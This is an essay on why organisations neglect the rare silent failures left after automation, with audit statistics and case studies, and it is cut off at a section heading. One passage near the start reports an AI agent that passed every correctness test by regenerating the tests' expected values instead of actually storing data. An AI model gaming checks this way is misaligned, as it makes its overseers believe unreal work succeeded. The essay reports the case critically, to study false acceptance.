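# Rare failures left after automation: why organisations neglect them and how to keep them in view

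## What automation leaves behind and why it is neglected

When an organisation automates a task, the system usually handles most cases well and a few badly. Those few cases tend to lose attention, staff and budget, even where they account for most of the remaining harm. The problem is older than artificial intelligence. Engineers and psychologists first met it in cockpits, control rooms and chemical plants, and it now arises wherever software makes large numbers of decisions.

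Suppose an insurance office receives 100,000 household claims a year. It used to employ forty claims handlers, but then it bought a system that reads each claim, compares it with the policy, and pays or refuses it. The system gets 99,000 claims right. The other 1,000 are *tail cases*, which are rare cases that an automated system handles badly or cannot handle, whether or not anyone notices. For example, a burst pipe might ruin two flats that three policies cover between them, a claimant might die between filing and payment, or a receipt might arrive handwritten in Portuguese.

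In 700 of these, the system detects that something does not fit and passes the claim to a person. These *handed-back cases* are a nuisance, but somebody knows about them. The system pays or refuses the other 300 wrongly and marks them closed. A tail case that a system gets wrong but treats as finished is a *silent failure*. The office learns of it only if the customer complains or a member of staff happens to check.

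The number of tail cases depends partly on which claims the office uses the system for. Before launch, staff tested it on claims under £5,000, written in English, from customers with a single policy. Those limits define its *operating range*, the conditions in which somebody has shown the system to be reliable. (For self-driving vehicles, this is called the operational design domain.) The system may still work outside that range, but nobody has shown that it does.

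More testing would reduce the number of rare failures but not eliminate them. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) explain why this is so for software written by AI agents. Written requirements only approximate what people want, and test conditions only approximate the world. They describe an agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent made it six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it did so by regenerating the test's predictable values instead of storing anything. Nobody had thought to specify that the store must keep the data it was given. They use the term "false acceptance" for software that passes its checks but would fail its users under some real condition, which is close to silent failure. Their argument is conceptual and limited to open, changing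 settings, which certainly include insurance.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation affects the people who still operate process plants and flight decks. Designers may see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove the operator from the system. But they can automate only what they can specify. The operator is left with the rest, "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that designers have often given little thought to supporting. Most of these tasks involve checking that the machine works or taking over when it doesn't.

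Taking over from an automated system is harder than running the process manually was. Physical skills decay without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced, making corrections that set the process swinging around its target. Knowledge decays too, because people recall best what they use often, and they develop a working understanding of a plant only by running it and seeing what happens. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator just summoned by an alarm has no time to do this. When an operator has to step in, something is probably wrong, so the operator needs more skill than average and a lighter workload than average.

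Watching the machine is no easier. Bainbridge cites laboratory work on vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that the company installed the machine because it decides better or faster than the operator, yet asks the operator to judge whether its decisions are right.

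Automatic control can also hide its own breakdown. A controller that compensates for a fault holds the readings steady until it no longer can, and by then the trend is beyond anyone's control. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously", meaning that designers should turn silent failures into ones that are handed back to people. The paper's final irony is that the most successful systems, which seldom need a person, may need the greatest investment in training people.

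The paper is an argument based on other people's studies, and not all of it applies to an office. A claims handler doesn't operate physical equipment and can usually spend an afternoon on a difficult file. But the part about knowledge applies very well. A handler who once settled 2,500 ordinary claims a year knew what they looked like and could recognise an odd one. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The same concern applies to the insurance office's next hires.

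These concerns were not new in 1983. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) revisits a 1951 air traffic control report edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. In that report, Fitts and nine co-authors urged "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor complex machines and take over when the machines break down. They also warned that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose some skill in manual flying. Such warnings have been on record for seventy-five years, so the neglect is hard to attribute to ignorance.

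### Jobs made of leftovers

The 1951 report is better known for the Fitts list, eleven statements about what people do better and what machines do better. Engineers still use the list, or variants of it, to divide work. De Winter and Dodou quote the psychologist James Reason on the problem with it: if someone can describe a task exactly, a machine should do it, and if not, the task falls to the ill-defined flexibility of a human being. This rule defines the human share of the work only as the tasks that nobody managed to describe exactly.

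Kitchen Soap's *A Mature Role for Automation* (2013), a blog post for software engineers, gives the practice its usual name, the "left-over principle", and traces the attitude to Alphonse Chapanis, one of Fitts's co-authors, who thought it reasonable to "mechanize everything that can be mechanized". The complaint against it, as Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) puts it, is that the remaining tasks may not make a "cohesive, meaningful or satisfying job role". In the insurance office, one of the remaining handlers might spend the morning on a dead claimant's estate, then twenty minutes on the Portuguese receipt, then the afternoon watching a screen of green ticks, a combination no manager would have designed as a job. Bainbridge called such work "very boring but very responsible" and mentioned one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise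 the operators switched the process to manual.

De Winter and Dodou nevertheless defend the list as a fair description of how engineers divide work. They are right that its critics, who prefer to talk of partnership between people and machines, seldom say which functions to automate. But one can accept the division and still object to leaving the human side undesigned. Somebody has to decide what the handler sees when a claim comes back, how often the handler practises on ordinary claims, and whom the handler can ask.

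### Four causes of neglect

The first cause is *stretch*, the gradual use of a system outside its operating range, or with less margin than it was approved with. An office whose system does well on claims under £5,000 will sooner or later try it on claims under £8,000. Nobody sees anything go wrong, so £8,000 becomes the next manager's starting point. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who investigated the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, called the underlying process *normalisation of deviance*, in which people come to accept a departure from the standard because nothing bad has followed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI.

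Ordinary measures are poor at showing rare failures. Suppose the insurance office's silent failures double in a year, from 300 to 600, while the number of handed-back cases stays the same. The share of closed claims that the system decided correctly falls from 99.7 percent to 99.4 percent, a drop that few managers would act on. Even this figure assumes that someone knows the right answer to every claim. The office probably counts claims closed and days taken to close them instead, and a silent failure looks like a success on both measures. An average also gives a £5 overpayment the same weight as a wrongly refused claim for a ruined kitchen. *Near misses*, events that could have caused harm but did not, may not appear in the figures at all. For example, a handler may notice a wrong refusal before the letter goes out and correct it without recording the error.

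Managers can neglect silent failures without being dishonest, because they gain little from looking for them. A manager who automates another five percent of claims can show a saving, but one who prevents fifty wrong refusals has nothing to show, since the refusals did not happen. Finding silent failures also makes the department's record worse, while customers bear most of the loss from those failures. Kroll and colleagues describe how such incentives move effort from safety to functionality, because people see safety work as adding cost and delay.

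Attention and skill weaken too, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. A person who has approved a thousand correct decisions in a row stops expecting a wrong one, and psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the *low-prevalence effect*). One remedy is the *seeded case*, a known test case that managers place in the normal flow of work to maintain and measure detection. The office also loses *fallback capacity*, meaning the people, skills, tools and time available to handle cases when the automation cannot. This loss usually goes unnoticed. For example, an experienced handler retires in a month when few cases are handed back, so nobody fills the post.

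Each of these would be manageable alone, but together they form a loop. The system has a good first year, so the office extends it to small businesses and cuts its remaining handlers from twelve to four. Business claims go wrong in ways that household claims did not, but the people who would have recognised the mistakes have left. Complaints stay low, perhaps because shopkeepers assume that the refusals were correct, and the office cites the low number when it proposes the next extension. Success brings wider use and fewer staff, and both make the next failure harder to see. The loop continues until a failure is so large that outsiders notice it.

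### High-reliability organisations

Some organisations seem to resist this. A *high-reliability organisation* runs a hazardous operation with far fewer serious accidents than its complexity would suggest. The idea comes from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, which in the mid-1980s began to study US Navy aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, including its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the group deliberately began with organisations that were highly prone to failure but had not failed.

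*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how aircraft carrier crews set the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft. Crews must set four separate engines for the weight and speed of each incoming plane, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening for a mistake. By April 1987 the USS Enterprise had completed 250,000 such landings, about a million settings, with no recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft. The Navy did not document errors that someone caught in time, so the record cannot show how often crews came close. Rochlin and colleagues thought constant turnover and retraining helped. They saw the combination of stability, routine and lack of challenge, which leads people to relax, as one of the great threats to reliability. Successful automation creates much the same conditions.

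From this and later work the organisational scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe drew five principles, which *Managing the Unexpected* (2007) presents for a general business audience:

- Preoccupation with failure means treating any lapse as a possible symptom of something larger. At Diablo Canyon, La Porte and Thomas (1993), in *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement*, met a radiation-safety manager who greeted government inspectors with a list of the plant's four or five worst problems.
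- Reluctance to simplify means distrusting the feeling that one has seen a case before. NASA's managers did the opposite in 2003, when they classed the debris that struck the shuttle Columbia as "almost in-family", more or less a known kind of event.
- Sensitivity to operations means close attention to the front line, where the work happens. The listeners on the carrier's communication nets are an example.
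- Commitment to resilience means keeping the ability to contain errors and recover from them. Most carrier officers know several jobs besides their own and could do them in an emergency.
- Deference to expertise means letting decisions move to whoever knows most, whatever their rank. The lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck has a duty to halt flights on seeing danger, and suffers no penalty for being wrong.

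It is harder to establish whether these habits cause the good records. Bourrier (2011) points out that the Berkeley group decided in advance which organisations counted as highly reliable, and La Porte and Thomas say that the one plant they studied is not representative. The principles are still useful for describing what neglectful organisations lack.

They also apply to offices. The third edition of *Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2015) describes Washington Mutual, an American bank that had bought a lender specialising in risky mortgages. In 2003 the compliance department sampled 270 of that lender's loans and found 40 percent unacceptable because of a critical error. The bank kept pushing such loans. When a later risk officer brought a warning, the chief executive replied "I don't like to hear bad news" and walked out, and in 2008 the bank failed. Hindsight makes such stories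 seem clearer than they were at the time, and 40 percent is hardly a rare failure. But the compliance department had found the problem five years before the bank failed, and it made no difference because nobody with authority wanted to know.

### When neglect is reasonable

An insurance manager might fairly reply that an office can trade safety against capacity more easily than an aircraft carrier can. Roberts reproduces a list of criteria for high-reliability organisations, one of which is that they cannot easily make this trade, because a first error may leave no chance to try again. In an office, attention costs money, some tail cases are harmless, and chasing every one would waste effort that could do more good elsewhere.

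The objection is right about some failures. Suppose that 200 of the 300 silent failures come from a rounding fault that overpays each customer by £5. They cost the office £1,000 a year. Staff would have to recheck all 99,300 closed claims to find them by hand, which would cost nearly £200,000 at £2 a claim, so the office should leave them alone. But suppose the other 100 are refusals of valid claims worth £3,000 on average. Customers then lose £300,000 a year, and the same recheck begins to look worthwhile, at least to anyone who counts the customers' money as well as the office's.

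But the office can do this sum only once it knows which failures it has. If nobody has looked, it doesn't know about either the rounding fault or the wrongful refusals, and "our errors are harmless" is a guess, probably an optimistic one. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations that assume a low probability of failure, sometimes on the manufacturer's word, and then ignore the risk because the number is small.

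Frequency is a poor guide to which rare failures matter. More useful criteria are how much harm a single failure can do, whether anyone can undo it, whether the same fault will repeat across thousands of claims, and whether the person affected is likely to notice and object. A customer who receives £5 too much loses nothing by staying quiet, but a widow who receives a polite letter refusing a valid claim may also stay quiet because she believes the letter.

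## Finding and measuring failures that ordinary figures hide

An office that has never looked for its silent failures still knows how many claims it closed and how quickly, what share the system closed without help, and how many customers complained. All of these figures can improve while the number of silent failures grows.

### Why the usual figures look good

An overall average can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose that 2 percent of an insurer's claims come from small businesses, and that the system gets 5 percent of those wrong but makes no mistakes with households. Its overall accuracy is 99.9 percent. If its error rate on business claims then doubles to 10 percent, the accuracy shown in the monthly report falls only to 99.8 percent.

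A target for the share of cases automated does more damage, because it counts silent failures as successes. (Banks and insurers call this share the straight-through processing rate, and call centres call it containment.) The office with 100,000 claims closes 99,300 automatically, 300 of them wrongly, and hands back 700. The quickest way for a manager to raise the share is to lower the confidence the system needs to decide a case alone. Suppose the system then closes 500 of the 700 and gets 400 of those wrong. The share automated rises from 99.3 to 99.8 percent, while silent failures rise from 300 to 700.

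Complaints are a poor check on either figure. To complain, a customer has to notice the mistake, believe that objecting will help, and find out how to do it. If one in twenty does, 990 wrong decisions produce about fifty complaints a year, roughly one a week, among all the other post. The number also falls when complaining gets harder, for example when an office hides its telephone number, even if the office makes just as many mistakes. Customers who abandon a claim halfway through an online form are even harder to detect, since most offices count only submitted claims.

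### The Texas City refinery

The best-known case of a good safety figure alongside a worsening hazard comes from oil refining. On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that makes high-octane ingredients for petrol. The unit included a 170-foot distillation tower that normally held about six and a half feet of liquid. Operators pumped liquid in for about three hours while the outlet valve, which should have been open, stayed shut. The level gauge covered only about the bottom nine feet, and its reading drifted slowly down as the liquid rose far above that range. By early afternoon the liquid stood at about 158 feet, but the gauge showed less than nine. A separate high-level alarm never sounded.

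Liquid overflowed into the relief system, which led to a drum with an open chimney rather than to a flare that would have burned off the vapour. The liquid shot out of the chimney, spread as a cloud and caught fire, probably from an idling pickup truck. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were contractors in or near temporary trailers that managers had placed close to the unit.

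BP had measured safety at the site mainly by its injury rate, which American employers calculate as recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, about a year's work for a hundred people. In 2004 the refinery's rate was among the lowest in its history and well below the average for US refineries. But the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated, found that leaks and other losses of containment had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The same drum had released flammable material in eight serious incidents since 1994. Accidents at the site killed three people in 2004, and in its safety plan for 2005 the refinery warned that it might well "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

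So some people at the refinery knew about the danger, but the injury rate didn't reflect it. That rate mostly counts falls, cuts and strained backs, which are common enough to produce a steady number. Better boots and handrails lower the rate without making a tower less likely to overfill. A panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had taken improving injury rates as a sign that its processes were safe, and that other companies had done the same.

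The lesson spread slowly, even within BP. On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were visiting the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to mark seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work for a day. The well blew out that evening and eleven people died.

### Indicators for the process itself

After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board asked the oil industry to develop measures of *process safety*, meaning control over fires, explosions and toxic releases rather than injuries to individual workers. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published Recommended Practice 754, a standard with four tiers of measures. Tier 1 covers the worst escapes of material, such as those that kill someone or exceed a set quantity within an hour, and Tier 2 covers smaller ones. Tier 3 counts challenges to the safety systems, such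 as a relief valve opening or a temperature going past its safe limit. Tier 4 tracks whether people are keeping up with safety work, for example by counting overdue inspections and unfinished training. Companies publish the top two tiers and use the lower two internally.

The tiers adapt fairly easily to an office. A wrongly refused claim for a ruined kitchen belongs in Tier 1, and a £50 underpayment in Tier 2. Tier 3 would include a wrong refusal that a handler caught before the letter went out, or a £12,000 claim that reached a system approved only for claims under £5,000. Tier 4 would include an audit two months late or an unfilled post among the remaining handlers. Britain's Health and Safety Executive recommended a similar pairing in 2006, with one measure of whether people maintain each important safeguard and one of whether it works.

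These indicators are useful because Tier 3 events are much more common than disasters, so their numbers can change before anyone dies. It is harder to show that the indicators predict disasters, because there are too few disasters for a convincing test. The count also depends on people recording what they see. A rise in recorded Tier 3 events may mean that the plant is getting worse or that its staff are reporting more honestly, and if a manager punishes the rise, staff will soon report fewer events. An office therefore needs at least one measure that does not depend on people reporting failures.

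### What a clean audit proves

The simplest way to measure hidden failures is a random audit. An auditor picks closed cases at random, decides each one again from the original documents, and compares the new decision with the original. Often the auditor finds nothing wrong, and how much that proves depends almost entirely on how many cases were checked.

Let p be the true failure rate and n the number of cases checked. The chance of finding no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean audit would happen only 5 percent of the time, so it solves

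(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It gives an upper limit on the failure rate, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. But an auditor who stops at n cannot rule out any rate below that limit with the usual confidence.

Consider a larger insurer that handles 1,000,000 claims a year and closes 990,000 of them automatically. It audits 300 of these and finds no mistakes, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 percent, or 9,900 silent failures a year. Suppose each failure costs £4,000, counting both the customer's loss and the company's.

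| Clean checks | Upper bound on failure rate | Silent failures still possible | Cost at £4,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 9,900 | £39.6 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 990 | £3.96 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 99 | £396,000 |

Automation saves this insurer £5 a case, or £4.95 million a year. Each wrongly closed claim costs £4,000, so if 0.1 percent of the closed claims are wrong, the failures cost £3.96 million, four fifths of the saving. The failures cancel the whole saving if 0.125 percent of closed claims, or one in 800, are wrong. To show that the error rate is below that, the insurer would have to check 2,400 claims and find no errors. Its audit of 300 is too small to show whether the automation is worth having. If the true rate were 0.1 percent, an audit of that size would still find no errors 74 percent of the time.

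This comparison makes the system look a little worse than it is, because the people it replaced also made mistakes. If they got 0.05 percent of the same claims wrong, automation is responsible for only 495 of the 990 failures, and the extra cost is £1.98 million. An insurer can estimate the human error rate by auditing some old claims that people decided, preferably while it still knows how to find them.

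Larger audits are also more likely to find at least one failure. At a true rate of 0.05 percent, 3,000 checks will do so about 78 percent of the time. One failure raises the upper bound on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. An auditor who finds one failure in 3,000 checks can therefore claim only that the rate is below 0.16 percent, which is no longer low enough to clear the insurer's break-even point. Since all tail cases are special cases, calling the failure one doesn't justify discounting it, though auditors may be tempted to do so.

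### When the rule of three misleads

The rule depends on three assumptions, any of which can be false in an ordinary office: every closed case had the same chance of selection, the auditor recognises every failure, and the checks are independent draws from the population the office wants to measure.

The bound is too low if the auditor misses some failures. If the auditor catches only a share s of them, the upper bound is 3/(s × n). With s at 60 percent, the upper bound after 3,000 clean checks is 0.17 percent, or 1,650 failures, instead of 990. Seeded cases are one way to measure s. Auditors who see the system's answer first are likely to agree with it, so they should record their own decision before looking.

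Failures often cluster, since a faulty update can spoil one day's claims and no others. This matters when the auditor draws cases in batches, for example by choosing 30 days and checking 100 claims from each to save effort. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of cases in each batch and ρ measures how alike the cases within a batch are. Even if ρ is only 0.05, the divisor is almost 6. The 3,000 checks then give about as much information as 500 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, or some 5,900 failures. Drawing claims one at a time from the whole year avoids this problem, but the resulting bound still doesn't cover failures from a faulty update the next year.

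A changing case mix is more serious, because no correction can fix it. A clean audit of household claims provides no evidence about the business claims the office adds in the spring. A new version of the system raises the same problem, because it may fail on cases the old one handled well. Strictly, the count of clean checks should return to zero after each such change. An office that updates its system every month and audits 300 cases between updates never gets its ceiling on the failure rate below 1 percent, unless it can argue that the updates left most of the system's behaviour unchanged.

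### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

The rule of three concerns how often failures happen. An office also wants to know whether it has met all the kinds there are, since it can write a rule or a test only for a kind it knows about. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out an estimate for problems of this sort while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. If n is the number of cases examined and N₁ is the number of types that have turned up exactly once, then

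chance that the next case is of an unseen type ≈ N₁/n.

If n cases are put in random order, the last one is of a type not found among the others only if that type appears once in the whole set. The chance of this is N₁/n, where N₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once. The next case to arrive is in nearly the same position, so the chance that it is of a new type is also about N₁/n.

Suppose the office with 100,000 claims has audited 10,000 closed ones over several years and found 30 failures. Twenty came from the rounding fault, and three were refusals caused by two policies covering the same flat. The other seven were each of a different kind, including the handwritten Portuguese receipt and the claimant who died before payment, so N₁ is 7. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 7 in 30, or 23 percent. Even if staff fully fixed every fault on the list,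 the office could still expect failures of unlisted kinds in about 7 of every 10,000 closed claims, or 70 a year.

An estimate from only 30 failures is rough, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. It also depends on how finely the auditor sorts the failures. The estimated chance of a new kind will be 100 percent if the auditor treats every failure as unique, and near zero if the auditor files everything under "data error". The sorting has to suit its purpose, so two failures should share a type if the same repair would have prevented both.

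Good-Turing also assumes independent draws from a stable mix. A faulty batch that produces one odd failure twenty times in an afternoon inflates n and adds nothing to N₁, so the estimate comes out too low. A new line of business brings kinds of failure that nobody could predict from counts of old ones. An N₁ of zero does not prove that the list is complete, especially when the list is short.

### Where to look

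An office needs several methods to find its silent failures as well as estimate their number, because each method misses different failures.

Measurement should begin with a random audit of closed cases, the only method that gives an unbiased overall failure rate. It can also find failures that nobody had imagined, but it measures small groups poorly. If small businesses make up 2 percent of claims, an audit of 3,000 will include only about 60 of theirs. Even if all 60 are correct, the upper bound on the failure rate for businesses is still 3/60, or 5 percent. The insurer with 990,000 closed claims could have 990 silent failures, all of them in business claims, and an audit of this size would find only three on average. The audit also misses anyone who never became a closed case, so it is worth also sampling abandoned forms and calls that ended early.

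Auditors should sample small groups more heavily, such as claims where a mistake would do great harm, claims near the edge of the operating range, refusals, and types of customer the system rarely handles. They must then weight the results by each group's share of all claims. Suppose 1,500 sampled business claims contain 75 failures, a rate of 5 percent, and 1,500 sampled household claims contain none. The raw failure rate is 2.5 percent, but businesses make only 2 percent of all claims, so the overall rate is 0.02 × 5 percent, or 0.1 percent. Reporting 2.5 percent would cause unnecessary alarm, and reporting only 0.1 percent would hide the failures among businesses. The report should therefore give both the group rate and the weighted total. Auditors must also continue the plain random sample, because heavier sampling of chosen groups misses harm concentrated in groups nobody thought to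 define, such as customers whose surnames contain an apostrophe.

The office also needs ways of detecting failures that it does not control. These might be an ombudsman's rulings, court judgments, a bank's records of disputed payments or, in the case of self-driving cars, cameras that a school district had fitted to its buses for other reasons. An outside detector doesn't rely on the office's definition of success, and a manager cannot switch it off when results are poor. But it is often slow, it depends on someone pursuing a case, and it usually supplies a count of failures without the total number of cases needed to calculate a failure rate.

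Two separate detectors can sometimes make up for that last fault. Suppose an internal search finds 60 wrong decisions, an ombudsman finds 20, and 4 cases appear on both lists. The internal search caught 4 of the ombudsman's 20, or a fifth. If its 60 cases are also a fifth of all failures, there are about 300 in total. Ecologists use the same calculation to count fish. The calculation assumes that the detectors are independent. They rarely are, because a glaring mistake is more likely to appear on both lists, so the true number is probably higher.

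Finally, the office can scan everything, as airlines do with *flight-data monitoring*. An aircraft records its speed, height, attitude, control positions and much else. After routine flights, including the great majority on which nothing went wrong, software compares these data with set limits and flags events such as a steep descent near the ground, a late flap setting or a hard landing. Analysts discard false alarms, look for patterns by airport and aircraft type, and may ask a crew what happened. Since 2005, international standards have required airlines that fly aircraft over 27 tonnes to have such a programme, although it is voluntary in the United States.

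Scanning records is useful because it can reveal failures that nobody has noticed or admitted. In 2014, a Gulfstream jet crashed on takeoff at Bedford, Massachusetts, killing seven people, after the crew tried to take off with a lock still on the controls. A full check of the controls would have revealed the lock. Using data that had been accumulating on the aircraft's recorder for months, investigators found that the same pilots had skipped the full check before 98 percent of their previous 175 takeoffs.

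An insurer can scan all 990,000 closed claims for a refusal followed by a second claim for the same damage, a sudden rise in one reason for refusal, or a payment far from what similar claims received. The computer time costs far less than the staff time for an audit. Scanning finds only failures that leave a trace in the data and that someone has written a rule for, although software that lists the most statistically unusual claims can help find failures that no rule covers. Neither method can detect an error when the facts that would reveal it are missing from the data. A widow's wrongly refused claim may have every field complete and look exactly like a correct refusal, so only a person who reads the documents will find the error. Staff can supply some of the missing information by reporting near misses, provided that reporting does not hurt them.

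### Putting a price on failure

The insurer's sum multiplied a failure rate by a cost. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, divide the rate into two parts. Their formula for the expected loss per decision is

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H].

F is a failure of the system, H is harm, S is the size of the loss, and A is the level of automation from 0 to 1. The middle term is the chance that a failure causes harm at that level of automation. This is ordinary conditional probability, despite the paper's Bayesian label, and it fits the first insurance office. One percent of the office's claims are tail cases, 30 percent of those become silent failures, and the average silent failure costs about £1,003 (200 overpayments of £5 and 100 wrong refusals of £3,000). The expected loss is therefore £3.01 a claim, or £301,000 a year. Separating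 the terms is useful because the office can reduce the loss by getting the system to hand back more of the claims it can't handle, even if the system becomes no more accurate.

Some of the advice that Srivastava and Sah draw from the formula is less secure. They argue that when the middle term is high, money spent on reducing it brings a proportionally higher return. But in a product of two terms, the return on reducing one depends on the size of the other. If most failures lead to harm, the direct implication is that preventing failures is worth more. Spending on oversight is of greater value only if oversight is easier to improve where there is little of it, which is plausible but which an office would have to check.

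Their definition of automation is also a problem. They score decision authority, the difficulty of overriding the system and the slowness of detection, and take the highest score as A. A system that decides alone gets the maximum of 1 for authority, so A stays at 1 however quickly staff detect mistakes. None of the audits and scans described above would therefore lower A or the predicted harm. An office would do better to drop A and measure the middle term directly, as the share of known tail cases that went through.

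The formula also assumes that the failure rate does not depend on how much the organisation automates. Stretch breaks this assumption, because each extension brings in cases the system handles less well. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge the problem in their main example, the trading firm Knight Capital. In August 2012 Knight installed new software with a configuration error that reactivated dormant code, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes. They suggest that heavy automation may have discouraged thorough testing.

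The paper's estimates for Knight deserve little weight. It treats the actual loss of $440 million as an expected loss, assumes a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 0.9 chance that a failure does harm, and concludes that each software installation had a 98 percent chance of failure. One disaster cannot yield a probability in this way. At those odds, almost any update would have bankrupted the firm. The estimates for the paper's two remedies also rest on assumed inputs. Better oversight cuts the expected loss to about $74 million and better testing to $45 million, which is an odd basis for concluding that Knight should have shifted its budget from the software to oversight.

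In a second example, about lending, the gain from human review depends heavily on a guess about how many failures reviewers catch. A lender decides 1,000 applications a month, 3 percent involve a failure, and each failure that gets through costs $50,000. With almost full automation, 85 percent of failures get through and the monthly loss is $1,275,000. With human review, only 15 percent get through and the loss falls to $225,000. Review costs $100,000, so the lender gains $950,000. But the example assumes that reviewers catch 85 percent of failures. If they caught 30 percent, the loss would be $1,050,000 and the gain only $125,000. Srivastava and Sah leave testing to future work, for which they want data on more than 500 incidents, the number of systems in use, and the failures that people caught in time, which few organisations record.

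Economists have reached a more dramatic asymmetry by another route. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model an economy as a set of tasks that all have to be done, so that the scarcest ones hold back the rest. They call these weak links. The important number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Below 1, it doesn't do so easily. If tasks with a share s of total costs became infinitely productive, output would grow by a factor of

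(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

A March 2026 draft uses a baseline elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3. At that value, infinite productivity in a third of the economy raises output by only 18 percent. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damage to one link can cause large losses.

Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, brings the idea to company boards with two figures from the work. A tenfold improvement in tasks worth 1 percent of GDP raises output by less than 1 percent, while a tenfold deterioration in the same tasks lowers it by 68 percent on impact. The second figure is startling, and it depends heavily on σ. If a task's productivity changes by a factor x while all labour and capital stay where they are, the production function in Jones and Tonetti multiplies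 output by

(1 − s + s × x^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)).

For tasks worth 1 percent, that gives:

| Elasticity of substitution | Tenfold improvement | Tenfold deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.3% | −68% |
| 0.3 | +0.4% | −39% |
| 0.5 | +0.9% | −8% |
| 1 | +2.3% | −2.3% |
| Perfect substitutes | +9% | −0.9% |

The 68 percent loss fits an elasticity of 0.2. At the March draft's baseline of 0.3, the loss is little more than half as large. In the table, the asymmetry reverses above an elasticity of 1, where the improvement gains more than the deterioration loses. This contradicts Neely's claim that the assumptions affect the size of the asymmetry but not its direction. Jones and Tonetti choose a value well below 1 because studies put the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3 to 0.7, and in their model this elasticity is an upper limit on σ. But those studies cover whole industries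 and economies, so they are not a sound basis for estimating a single company's losses.

Which model a company should use depends on where the failure happens. Neely gives two examples from November 2026: a faulty router in Arkansas that halted flights across the United States, and a breakdown in Delta's system for calculating aircraft weight and balance, which delayed more than 1,000 flights. The weak-link model describes these failures well because every flight needs those steps, so a failure in one stops work that was otherwise ready to go. People also notice such failures within minutes. Most silent failures don't stop other work. An office that wrongly refuses one claim can still settle the next, so the losses add up one at a time, and the number of failures multiplied by the cost of each is the better guide. An insurer should use the weak-link model to decide which steps need a manual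 fallback, and the audit to find out what the rest of its automation is costing.

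## Setting the limits of an automated system and holding to them

An audit measures how a system performed on past cases. Later cases will probably be different, partly because people ask more of a system that works well. Someone therefore has to set the limits of the system's operating range and notice when cases fall outside them.

### Why limits move

David Woods, an American engineer who studies how people and machines share hazardous work, calls the general pattern the *law of stretched systems*. When a system improves, the organisation usually uses up the extra margin by doing more, working faster or employing fewer people, until the system is running close to capacity again.

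The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described a slower process in 1997. In his model, everyday work shifts within limits set by bankruptcy, unbearable workload and accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find shortcuts to avoid overwork. Both tend to move the work towards accidents. This is hard to notice in a system with several layers of protection, because someone who crosses a safe limit usually sees nothing happen. Rasmussen advised making the limit visible and teaching people to work near it, since campaigns telling them to be careful have to counter constant pressure from costs and workload.

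If Woods is right, margins should shrink after an improvement. Rasmussen's model implies that they shrink even without one, and faster when money or staff are short. An office could test both accounts by recording a few margins every month, such as the share of claims near the value limit and the minutes spent on each review, and checking how they change after a software upgrade and after a budget cut.

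Few organisations have done this, and most of the evidence for it comes from accident investigations. That evidence is weak because investigators rarely study organisations that kept their margin. Taken strictly, Woods's law is false. Airlines fly far more passengers than in 1970 and have far fewer fatal accidents per flight, so they must have kept some of the improvement as safety. A defender can always reply that the stretching has not happened yet, which makes the law hard to refute. Rasmussen's model has no units, so nobody can use it to calculate how far a particular office is from an accident. Both are better treated as advice on what to watch than as forecasts.

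### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

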